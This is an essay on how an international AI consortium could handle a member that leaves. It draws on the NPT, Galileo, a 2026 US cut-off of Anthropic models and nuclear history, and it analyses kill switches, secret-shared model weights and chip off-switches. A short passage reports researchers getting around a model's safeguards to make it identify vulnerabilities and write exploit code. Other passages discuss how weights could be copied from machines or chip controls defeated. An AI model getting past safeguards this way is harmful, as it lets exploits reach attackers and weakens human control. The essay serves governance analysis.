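The order of events in the winter of 2002–03 also counts against the claim. North Korea cut the seals between 22 and 24 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, two weeks before it announced its withdrawal. It had also obstructed inspections in 1993 and 1994 without leaving the treaty. It already had the control of the site that it needed to restart its facilities.

Withdrawal freed North Korea from the treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons and its requirement to accept inspections. Le Mon notes that the 2006 test would have clearly violated the treaty if North Korea had still been a party. But leaving did not protect it from punishment, and the Security Council imposed sanctions under the UN Charter five days after the test.

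North Korea also added to its stock of plutonium after it left. Within months, the United States claimed to have evidence of activity at the separation plant. In 2005 North Korea unloaded more fuel from the reactor, which analysts estimated could yield enough plutonium for one to three weapons. This would probably not have happened under the freeze, but the freeze came from a separate agreement with the United States, and North Korea had ended it before leaving the NPT. The end of the freeze therefore explains the new plutonium better than the withdrawal does, though the two decisions came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

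The treaty still did some good while North Korea belonged to it. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) credits the inspections with exposing the violations, which made the 1994 diplomacy possible, although the treaty could not by itself prevent North Korea from leaving or building weapons. During the freeze that followed, Yongbyon produced no plutonium for eight years.

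Nobody outside North Korea knows when it decided to seek a weapon, so the three years and nine months between its withdrawal and its first test should not be taken as its breakout time. The International Peace Institute reports that some experts date the start of the weapons programme to the 1970s and others to considerably later. North Korea may have decided gradually, keeping its options open for years before it used them.

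### How far the comparison with a shared advisor holds

North Korea built up nearly everything that mattered before it announced its withdrawal. Member M could likewise build up its answer archive before announcing its own, so its partners would have more influence over what it collected as a member than over what it took when it left.

The drafters of M's obligations could repeat a weakness in the safeguards agreement. If M promised not to train its own model on the advisor's answers, but the promise lasted only while M was a member, like the duty in Article 26, it would lapse on the day M first had a strong reason to break it. M could also do what North Korea did with its notice of withdrawal. It could suspend the notice with one day left, then consult the advisor for years while keeping the right to leave at one day's notice. One sentence in the treaty saying that a suspended notice lapses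 would prevent this.

The comparison fails on live access, because NPT members share no central machine that the remaining members can switch off. North Korea's reactor stood on its own territory and could keep producing plutonium after the withdrawal, whereas M's archive would produce no new answers. A member that hosted the machine would be in a position closer to North Korea's.

Other states could withdraw some support from North Korea. The IAEA stopped its technical assistance in 1994, and the oil deliveries ended within weeks of the American accusations in 2002. Neither step disabled anything at Yongbyon. North Korea had received the oil in exchange for restraint, and it cited the loss of the oil as its reason for ending the freeze. Live access to the advisor, by contrast, would be the capability itself, so M would be weaker as soon as that access ended.

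The NPT's members could also leave North Korea's status vague for more than twenty years because they were not providing it with a service under the treaty. A consortium could not do the same with M, because whoever ran the advisor would have to decide whether to answer M's next question.

Plutonium production leaves physical traces that IAEA inspectors could sample. M's partners would not have this advantage, because copying an archive leaves no such traces.

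## Losing access: Britain and Galileo, and the AI cut-off of June 2026

North Korea could keep its reactor running without anyone's permission, but a member of an AI consortium would depend on live access to the advisor, and could do some of its work only with the other members' permission. If that permission ended, the work would stop, even if the member had paid for the advisor or built part of it.

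Britain helped to design and build Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. When it left the EU, it lost its place in the programme and its right to the most secure signal. Users of AI models lost access in a similar way in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models.

### Galileo's open signal and its secure one

A navigation receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. Galileo's satellites broadcast a free, open signal, which ordinary phones use, and an encrypted one called the Public Regulated Service (PRS). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) says PRS is for government-authorised users whose work is sensitive and needs a continuous signal. According to the Centre for European Reform (2018), PRS uses a range of frequencies, so it should keep working even if an enemy jams every other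 Galileo transmission. It also protects users against spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false signals to mislead receivers.

The EU could hardly deny one country the open signal, since any receiver in view of the satellites can pick it up. PRS is easier to withhold because its receivers need secret keys, which the operator can stop renewing. The shared advisor would resemble PRS in this respect.

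The EU reserved PRS for its members partly for the same reasons it built Galileo. Whoever runs a navigation system can degrade the signal or deny it to others, as RUSI's *Brexit in Space* explains, and European governments wanted a system that the United States did not control. An outsider that knew how the secure signal worked might also leak the details or use them to attack it. Under a 2011 EU decision, adopted while Britain was a member, outsiders can use PRS only after concluding agreements with the EU. The trade magazine Inside GNSS reported in late 2020 that such agreements could allow a country to make PRS receivers, but not the security modules inside them.

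### The talks of 2018

Britain had been involved in Galileo since the programme began, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2019), an American research organisation. Press reports put its contribution at £1.2 billion. The UK government's *Technical Note* of May 2018 states that British organisations had worked on the satellites' payloads, the ground control system and the PRS software. Britain also hosted sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island, and had agreed to host a back-up security monitoring centre at Swanwick in southern England.

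The EU began closing Galileo to Britain well before Britain left. In January 2018, ten months after Britain gave notice of leaving the EU, the European Commission wrote that British involvement in security discussions "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. It shut British officials out of discussions about how Galileo and PRS would develop after 2019, and British firms could not bid for secure contracts. It also moved the back-up monitoring centre to Spain because of Brexit, a Commission spokesperson told RUSI.

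The Commission's argument is weak when applied to what British engineers already knew, since some had helped to write the PRS software. It is stronger for later changes to the system, which Britain would have learned about shortly before becoming an outsider. A consortium would have the same reason to withhold plans for the advisor's next version from a departing member, even if it kept answering that member's questions.

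Britain objected that the exclusion contradicted a joint report of December 2017, under which British participants would remain eligible for EU programmes until the end of the 2014–20 budget. The exclusion continued anyway, so a promise of full access during the notice period didn't protect Britain.

The British negotiators gave up seats at most programme meetings and, except where British infrastructure was involved, the power to trigger restrictions on the service. In return they wanted guaranteed access to PRS, enough security information to check how the system performed, and the right to make security modules. They also wanted British firms to be able to compete for all contracts and British officials to attend security meetings. They argued that permission merely to use the signal would not be enough, because Britain could not then be sure of the signal's integrity.

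They also warned that excluding British industry could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost. They said that Britain might build its own system and that, if it lost access, it would want to discuss what it had already paid. Newspapers suggested that it could claim about £1 billion, according to *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav* (2018). Guto Bebb, a defence minister, told a House of Commons committee that Britain's red lines were reasonable, but he doubted that the EU would change its decision.

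On 1 December 2018 the government confirmed that Britain would not use PRS. Its armed forces had been due to have access to the signal, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018). Defence Online (2018) reports that the security agencies believed using the secure parts of the system would not be in Britain's interests unless it had been fully involved in developing them.

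Britain therefore lost its role in making PRS and then turned down an offer to use the signal on lesser terms. Inside GNSS reported that by late 2020 the EU had offered to cooperate through an access agreement, but Britain had not asked to open negotiations.

A state that left an AI consortium could face the same choice. Even if it could buy access as an outsider, it would no longer have people inside the project to check the model, and it could not easily tell whether the model was giving it worse answers than members received. It might accept that risk for questions about a vaccine plant but not for questions about its own defences.

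### What Britain lost and what it kept

Britain left Galileo in January 2021, when the Brexit transition period ended. It also left EGNOS, a European system that makes satellite navigation signals reliable enough for uses such as aviation. The UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme* sets out the consequences.

| | Lost | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | PRS and the EGNOS safety-of-life service | The open signals of Galileo and EGNOS |
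| Work | UK-based firms' right to bid for EU satellite navigation contracts | The firms and their engineers, and bids through subsidiaries in the EU |
| Influence | Any part in developing Galileo or EGNOS | Membership of the European Space Agency (ESA), which is separate from the EU |

Most people in Britain noticed nothing, because their phones still received Galileo's open signal. The armed forces were not yet using the Public Regulated Service (PRS), which the UK government, in its guidance for a no-deal Brexit, had expected to be available only from the mid-2020s. Losing access therefore meant changing their plans for PRS.

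The EGNOS safety service is closer to a loss of live access because British users already had it. Agence Europe reports that they lost it on 25 June 2021 and that its main use was in aviation. The cause was partly money. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it had sought continued access, but the EU had demanded a significant financial contribution. A consortium could likewise cut off a former member over the price of access, even if it had no concerns about secrecy.

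Britain was also less able to keep its engineers than the table suggests. British space companies have reported losing contracts and coming under pressure to relocate, according to a policy brief from the University of Leicester. Their EU subsidiaries can still bid for Galileo work, so the companies have a reason to move jobs to them. Member M might bring its 40 engineers home and later lose some of them the same way if the consortium remained the best place to do the work they knew.

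### Why Britain did not build its own system

In August 2018 Theresa May, the prime minister, set aside £92 million to study a British satellite navigation system. The UK Space Agency led the study, which was meant to take 18 months and cover a conventional system with both open and encrypted signals. More than fifty British companies expressed interest. Press estimates of the building cost ranged from about £3 billion to £5 billion, roughly two and a half to four times what Britain had reportedly paid towards Galileo.

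The government ended the programme in September 2020, when it had outline plans but no satellites. The UK government's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* cites a Cabinet Office study, which concluded that officials needed to examine more options to find good value for money. A new programme would consider satellites in different orbits and sharing costs with allies. By November 2021 it had developed ten concepts for positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), which the UK Space Agency's *Space-based PNT Technical Concepts* summarises. Britain has not built a navigation constellation from any of them.

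Lack of knowledge probably wasn't the main obstacle to a British satellite navigation system. In 2018 RUSI thought Britain was well placed to build and run its own, though only as a last resort. According to an article in The Conversation, British industry already had much of the necessary capability. The government went further and called a domestic system economically viable, but it was bargaining with the EU at the time. Britain stopped before building anything, so nobody found out whether its experience with parts of Galileo was enough for a complete system.

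Cost is a better explanation. A British system would have cost billions of pounds and given most users little they did not already have, because Britain could still use the American Global Positioning System (GPS). John Pottle, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Inside GNSS that open signals were enough for most purposes. He also understood that Brexit had not affected Britain's military use of encrypted GPS, so in many ways there was no immediate problem to solve.

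Ian Annett, deputy head of the UK Space Agency, made the case for a British capability, arguing that losing satellite navigation and timing could cost the economy up to £1 billion a day. At that rate, a £4 billion system would pay for itself by preventing four days of complete loss. However, leaving Galileo had not caused such a loss, and Annett saw no reason to think the United States would deny Britain GPS. He was more concerned about hostile jamming, which might also work against British signals.

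A new British system would also have taken many years, even with experienced engineers. Britain had worked on Galileo from the beginning, yet in 2018 Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) was still years away. Until the British system was ready, the armed forces would have relied on GPS anyway.

GPS seems to me the decisive factor, because it made both the cost and the delay hard to justify.

For M, the equivalent would be a commercial or allied AI model that could answer most of its questions. If such a model existed, M might never build its own, no matter how much its engineers knew. If the shared advisor were far better than any alternative, M would have a much stronger reason to pay for its own than Britain had. Britain's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether M could build a substitute, but better evidence that a former member may not try.

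### British policy in 2026

Britain now puts more effort into coping with a loss of satellite navigation than into owning satellites. In October 2023 it published a plan to make these services more resilient, and it then set up a National PNT Office to coordinate the work. In 2025 it committed £57 million to ESA's navigation programmes, according to the UK Space Agency's *Space PNT*, which lists no plan for a British constellation. The UK government (2022) also revoked its own regulations on PRS. Its current guidance still lists PRS among Britain's losses and mentions no talks on regaining it.

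Relations with the EU have improved in other areas. Britain rejoined Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, in January 2024. The security and defence partnership agreed in May 2025 provides for cooperation on space, according to Chatham House's *The UK will not join the EU’s new defence fund* (2025). But *Challenges to defence cooperation between the EU and the United Kingdom* (Parzonka, 2026) found that the partnership had produced no tangible results by June 2026. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), issued after a summit on 20 November, the leaders said they were implementing it.

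Britain could still seek an agreement on PRS. The University of Leicester's brief recommends as a model Norway's arrangement, under which a country outside the EU accepts security rules and contributes money in return for access. Canada, also outside the EU, has opened formal talks on access to Galileo, according to RNTF's *Canada Opens Formal Talks on Galileo Access as Arctic GPS Accuracy Degrades* (2026). Britain had difficulty in 2018 because it wanted more than access. A former member used to helping run a service may find a customer's terms harder to accept than a newcomer would.

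### The American order of 12 June 2026

Britain had almost three years between the Commission's letter and the end of its participation in Galileo, while Anthropic's customers had no warning of their cut-off. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

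At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

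The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

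The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models. His department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

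### How allies responded

Before the order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to search their computer systems for weaknesses. They included organisations in health care, communications, power and water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The EU was also seeking access to study the model's implications.

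The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomats described a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but they had not settled who would qualify. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

Under a company-based scheme, an allied government would have no access of its own unless an American supplier or official chose to include it. A country-based scheme would be more like consortium membership, but without ownership or votes. Both would still depend on American permission. The commitments Sobhan lists were promises from Anthropic to the US government, and none gave allies a right to be consulted before another cut-off.

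American organisations were the first to get Mythos back. The US government approved access for a group of them on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still working with officials to extend it to other partners in the US and abroad. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Switching to another American supplier would not have removed the problem, because OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request.

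### What the cut-off means for a consortium

The supplier's government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, who had not withdrawn from anything and had no treaty, votes or notice period. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how partners would treat a member that left lawfully. It shows how quickly users can lose a model that runs on someone else's computers, even when the supplier disagrees with the cut-off.

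It also shows that a government can order a selective cut-off more easily than a company can carry one out. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and could not sort them by nationality. A consortium with nine member governments could close M's account without disturbing the other members. M's 40 seconded engineers would be harder to cut off, since they would work alongside everyone else. If the consortium barred M's nationals, as the American order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, it would lose their labour immediately.

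A member could also lose live access without leaving. In a project like Forethought's, with half its computing capacity in the United States, the American government could order the operator to stop serving foreigners. The operator might obey before the other members could enforce their treaty rights. Data centres in other founding countries would help only if they could run the advisor without the American ones.

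The order lasted 18 days, and customers could use other models in the meantime. They had been using Fable for only three days, too little time to build a large archive or reorganise much of their work around it. Anthropic's account of the order mentions no requirement to delete answers customers had already received. After three years, M would have far more answers to keep, and probably far more work that would stop without new ones.

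## What can be switched off: keys, shares of a model and computers on a member's soil

Revocation means cancelling a permission so that something it allowed stops working. It works when the user needs someone else's help for each use. The consortium's computers check M's account before answering each question M puts to the shared advisor, so the operator can revoke M's live access by closing the account. The EU can similarly shut a receiver out of Galileo's encrypted signal by not renewing the receiver's keys.

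M can reread an answer stored in its own ministry without anyone's help. The consortium could send answers in locked files that need a new key each time they are opened, and later stop issuing keys. That would slow M down, but officials could retype answers or photograph the screen while they still had access.

### Splitting a secret so that one member cannot use it

The other members cannot take back a founder's share of the model, but they can make it useless.

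Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests splitting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing or something similar. Shamir's method divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can recover it, while any fewer reveal nothing about it. In practice the secret would probably be the key that decrypts the weights, since the key is far smaller than the weights.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x has a height of 7 at x = 0. Members 1, 2 and 3 receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points fix a line, so Members 1 and 2 can work out that it rises by 3 at each step, go back one step from 10 and find 7. Member 3 cannot do this alone, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height.

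Member 3 now leaves and keeps its share, 16. The other two choose a second line that is zero at x = 0, here y = 2x, and each adds the line's height at their own x to their share.

| Member | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 (has left) | 16 | nothing | none (it would be 22) |

The new shares lie on the line y = 7 + 5x, so they still give 7. Member 3's old share, 16, is not on this line. If member 3 stole the new 12 and combined it with its 16, it would get 10, and with the new 17 it would get 19. But if it found out that the others had added 2x, it could add 6 to its old share and have a valid share again. The remaining members therefore have to choose the second line at random and keep it secret.

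In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed renewing shares periodically in this way, because an attacker with enough time might collect old shares one by one. In the version that *Pivot* (2026) describes, every holder contributes its own random adjustment, so nobody has to trust a single member to choose the adjustment.

Real systems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, because with ordinary arithmetic a single member's share can reveal something about the secret. If Member 3 knew that the secret and the slope were both positive whole numbers, it could narrow the secret down to 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13.

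The remaining members must also delete their old shares. If Member 1 kept its old share, 10, on a forgotten backup, Member 3 could steal it and recover the secret. The number of members who leave between renewals must also stay below the threshold. If Members 2 and 3 left on the same day, their shares, 13 and 16, would give them the secret. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) states this as a limit on attackers, who must compromise enough holders between two consecutive renewals.

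Renewing the shares of a decryption key does not change the key. If a departing member had ever obtained the whole key, the others would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new one, and the old key would still open any old encrypted copy the member had kept.

### When six of nine founders must agree

Under Forethought's two-thirds rule for decrypting the weights, M would need five old shares from other founders if it left alone. Once the shares had been renewed and the old ones properly deleted, there would be none left for M to find. If several founders left together, it would take six of them to decrypt the model.

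A smaller group could still block decryption. If four founders left with their shares, the remaining five would be one short of the threshold for decrypting the model. To avoid this, they would have to change the arrangement while the four were still cooperating. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes a way to make such a change, in which the current holders split their shares and send the pieces to a new group, which may have a different threshold.

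Even M's departure alone would make it easier for those who stayed to block decryption. Two-thirds of eight is five and a third, so the threshold would still be six, and three founders could block decryption instead of four.

### Why the machine matters more than the shares

To run an encrypted model, the operator has to decrypt the weights on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them without consulting the shareholders again. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but this takes so much extra computation that operators do not run large models that way.

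A more practical protection is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that is meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has one. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into Intel's older equivalent, in some cases by tampering with the chip's voltage. A thief needs only one copy of a model, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a powerful one.

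So a founder with one share and no machines is in a weak position, but a host member could be in a strong one even without a share.

### A host that leaves

Suppose M did host one of the data centres and left on bad terms. The advisor's decrypted weights might be in the memory of the machines there. Closing M's account would achieve little if M's engineers could use those machines directly.

The other members could send the machines an order to shut down, but M could unplug the cable that carried it. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. A chip that needs regular permission stops when the permission runs out, even if no message reaches it.

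Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how engineers could build this. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, and each circuit would control some operation that the chip cannot do without. The process has four steps:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants permission.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
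3. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation, and at zero the circuit stops working.

The host cannot reuse an old licence because the circuit generates a new number each time. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so if the host unplugged the machines to move them, they would be locked when it plugged them back in.

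Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down a data centre. A departing host could use those days to try to copy the weights. It could also attack the chips, although it would have to disable most of the circuits on each one without damaging the rest. Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion, and treats a state that openly holds the chips as a harder case. A departing host would be such a state and could work on the chips for years.

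### Who should hold the kill switches

Forethought proposes giving every founding country access to kill switches, mainly to guard against an American takeover. If the eight founders other than the United States divided their half of the computers equally, each would host about 6% of the total. Losing one of these countries would therefore be a minor setback, but losing the United States could end the project.

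The proposal does not settle whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one could, a small founder would have real protection against an American takeover. But a former member that kept its switch could threaten to stop the advisor for everybody, or stop it to deny a rival the advisor's help in a war.

If the switch is an expiring permission, the outcome depends on how many founders must sign each renewal.

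| Signatures needed | How many founders must refuse to stop a computer | Could a departing host keep its own computers running? |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | One | No |
| Any six | Four | No |
| Any one | Nine | Yes, while its signing key still works |

Requiring all nine signatures lets one departing member stop everything by not signing. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse version of this problem, for chips whose software expires unless every major state signs an update. A state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept running. They propose letting some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing software.

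Requiring only one signature has the opposite problem, because a host could keep licensing itself. Requiring six of nine avoids both problems when one member leaves, but a small founder could no longer stop an American takeover without three allies.

The founders would also need a way to remove a departing member from the signing. In Petrie's design, the chip checks licences against a public key that the manufacturer has permanently wired into it. If each founder had its own key, the others could not remove M's from chips already in use. They could instead split a single signing key into shares and renew the shares when M left. The key itself would stay the same, so the chips would not need to change. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* describes shared signing with renewable shares for a signature standard meant to resist quantum computers.

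Forethought doubts that the United States would accept kill switches held by everyone, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. This would limit the damage a departing member could do. If the chips in each building belonged to several founders, the other owners could also destroy their chips before a departing host used them.

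### Warheads without launch codes

Ukraine was once in a position similar to a departing host's. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, well over a thousand of its long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Ukraine could not readily use them because Moscow kept the launch codes. By 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for security assurances and fuel for its nuclear power stations.

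Ukraine's experience suggests that locked equipment can still have bargaining value, because the other side wants it back or wants to be sure that nobody unlocks it. A host with locked chips would probably get less for them, because a locked chip is good for little else and newer chips soon overtake it, while warheads contain material that a state can reuse in other weapons. The decrypted weights would be more valuable than the chips, and the host might copy them before the lock took effect. Partners can reduce this risk by acting early, as the EU did when it moved Galileo's back-up monitoring centre out of England before Britain left.

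### What the hardware can do in 2026

Nobody has built a chip to Petrie's design. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and found that off-switches inside chips still needed research and development. Joint control, in which several governments must cryptographically approve a training run, had no prototype. Ansari thought the main objection to remote disablement was political, because many states would refuse to give anyone else that power over their computers. A consortium might overcome this objection more easily than a global treaty, because its members would own the computers jointly and could share the power to disable them.

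Simpler controls are further along. Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts, and Intel sells processors with features it unlocks for a fee. Engineers have also demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). These checks time a signal between the chip and servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the checks give only a rough position and don't show what the chip is doing. The partners of a departing host would already know where the machines were, so a location check would help them only if the host moved the chips.

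American legislation also addresses the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require that, within a year of its becoming law, exported AI chips have a way to show whether smugglers have diverted them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia had privately called the tracking feasible, although an industry group it belongs to had called it potentially infeasible. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

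Nvidia has opposed kill switches in exported chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It has developed optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and could show where the chips are, but it told CNBC, in a statement that Vietnam Star republished, that nobody could use the software to disable them.

A consortium that wanted off-switches would therefore have to commission them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the least mature controls, and another four years before enough chips have them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips already in use, which lack these controls, will keep working for a long time. The consortium might also need something less drastic than a complete shutdown, especially if the host's hospitals used the same data centre. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that switching off a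 whole chip disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that slows AI down by degrees.

A consortium that opened its data centres before such chips existed would have to rely on the model's location. It could run the advisor only in countries it expected to remain members, and let the other members connect from abroad. If a host gave notice of withdrawal anyway, the partners could erase the weights from its machines while their staff still had access to the building.

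## Scientists who took knowledge home from joint nuclear work

The remaining members could erase the advisor's weights from a departing host's machines, but Member M's 40 engineers would keep what they had learned.

Britain, France, China and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons after some of their scientists had worked on programmes shared with other countries. Knowledge spread in three ways. Scientists gained experience from authorised work. Some people unlawfully copied or passed on secret documents. Others learned which companies made the necessary equipment and whom to contact there.

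### Britain and the Manhattan Project

In 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, British scientists thought they were ahead of the Americans, and the government showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that British research was "a dwindling asset".

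Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to pool their nuclear work. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, and some worked on the bomb itself at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted strict limits on what they learned, and they saw little of the plants that produced plutonium.

The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, stopped Americans from sharing nuclear information with the British. Anyone who passed on "restricted data", which included civilian information, could face the death penalty. British scientists could still use what they remembered. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, went back to the United States in 1946, at Groves's request, to help with its weapons work. According to the Nuclear Museum, he watched that year's tests at Bikini Atoll and later led the development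 of the first British bomb.

The British government secretly decided to build that bomb in January 1947. Its scientists already knew a good deal about the weapon but still had to build an industry to supply the plutonium. A British reactor started up in July 1948, according to *Britain Goes Nuclear*. A new agreement with the United States gave Britain access to some technical information, but the two governments soon disagreed about how far it should cover plutonium production. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, six years after the McMahon Act.

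Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, headed theoretical physics after the war at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, where he could lawfully use what he had learned in America. He also illegally gave the Soviet Union secret material from Los Alamos. Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviet Union managed to test a bomb in 1949, three years before Britain, even though British scientists had helped with the work at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union also put far more resources into its programme than Britain did.

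### France and the Montreal Laboratory

According to the Nuclear Museum, five French scientists worked on the wartime project in England and Canada: Lew Kowarski, Hans von Halban, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Auger and Jules Guéron. They came together at the Montreal Laboratory, a British-Canadian centre for research on reactors and plutonium.

Goldschmidt, a chemist, also worked on plutonium in Chicago with the American chemist Glenn Seaborg. Theatrum Belli, summarising a French doctoral thesis, reports that Goldschmidt took what he learned back to Canada, along with a few micrograms of plutonium. The thesis argues that Louis Rapkine, who organised the Free French scientific mission, had arranged the visit, which historians had treated as a lucky accident. Kowarski led the design of ZEEP, a small reactor that started up in Canada in September 1945 and was the first to operate outside the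 United States.

The French scientists had no part in designing the bomb. American officials distrusted them and considered interning them, partly because they saw France as a future rival. When the wartime work ended, most of the scientists went home with a good understanding of reactors and plutonium chemistry. France still had to build the plants and work out how to make a weapon.

France tested its first bomb in February 1960, about 14 years later. Much of the delay was political, because French governments did not commit to a weapon until the mid-1950s. According to the Nuclear Museum, Goldschmidt is sometimes called the father of the French bomb. This suggests that a very small group can matter if it includes the right people.

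### China, Dubna and the Soviet advisers

China took part in the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which eleven socialist countries founded in 1956 at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half of the institute's costs and China paid a fifth. All members were entitled to the research results, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012). China also received separate Soviet help, which contributed much more to its bomb than the institute did.

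Dubna gave Chinese physicists access to some of the best equipment in the world, but they used it for open research on particles. The Soviet Union had converted one of its secret laboratories into this international institute (da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*). Wang Ganchang, who became a deputy director, led a group that discovered a new particle after examining more than 40,000 photographs. He returned to Beijing in December 1960 and joined the bomb project, according to JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022).

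Shen and Xia credit Dubna with laying much of the "theoretical and personnel foundation" for China's weapons programme. Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021), in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*, similarly conclude that the institute gave China's nuclear industry people with practical research experience. But Dubna was one source of expertise among several, and many of those people were accomplished scientists before they arrived. Wang Ganchang had earned his doctorate in Berlin in the 1930s, and Deng Jiaxian, a chief designer of the bomb, had studied at Purdue University in the United States. Wang (2010), in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, gives an estimate that 2,000 scientists returned to China from abroad between 1949 and 1956.

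The separate Soviet programme gave China a research reactor, plant designs, industrial equipment and hundreds of advisers. In 1957 the Soviet Union also promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. But it let each weapons specialist lecture only on the part of a 1951 design he had been responsible for, and it refused to share a newer design. Some teachers sent to China received no instructions about what was secret. Because they feared punishment, they kept quiet or repeated what the Chinese could read in newspapers.

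Relations between the two governments worsened after China shelled a Taiwanese-held island in 1958 without consulting its ally. In June 1959 the Soviet Union withheld the teaching model, and by 23 August 1960 all its nuclear advisers had left. They took important blueprints with them, although some gave documents to Chinese colleagues before leaving. Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build were complete that September. Another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

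China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, just over four years after the last advisers left. When its leaders decided in July 1959 to continue alone, they had expected to need eight years.

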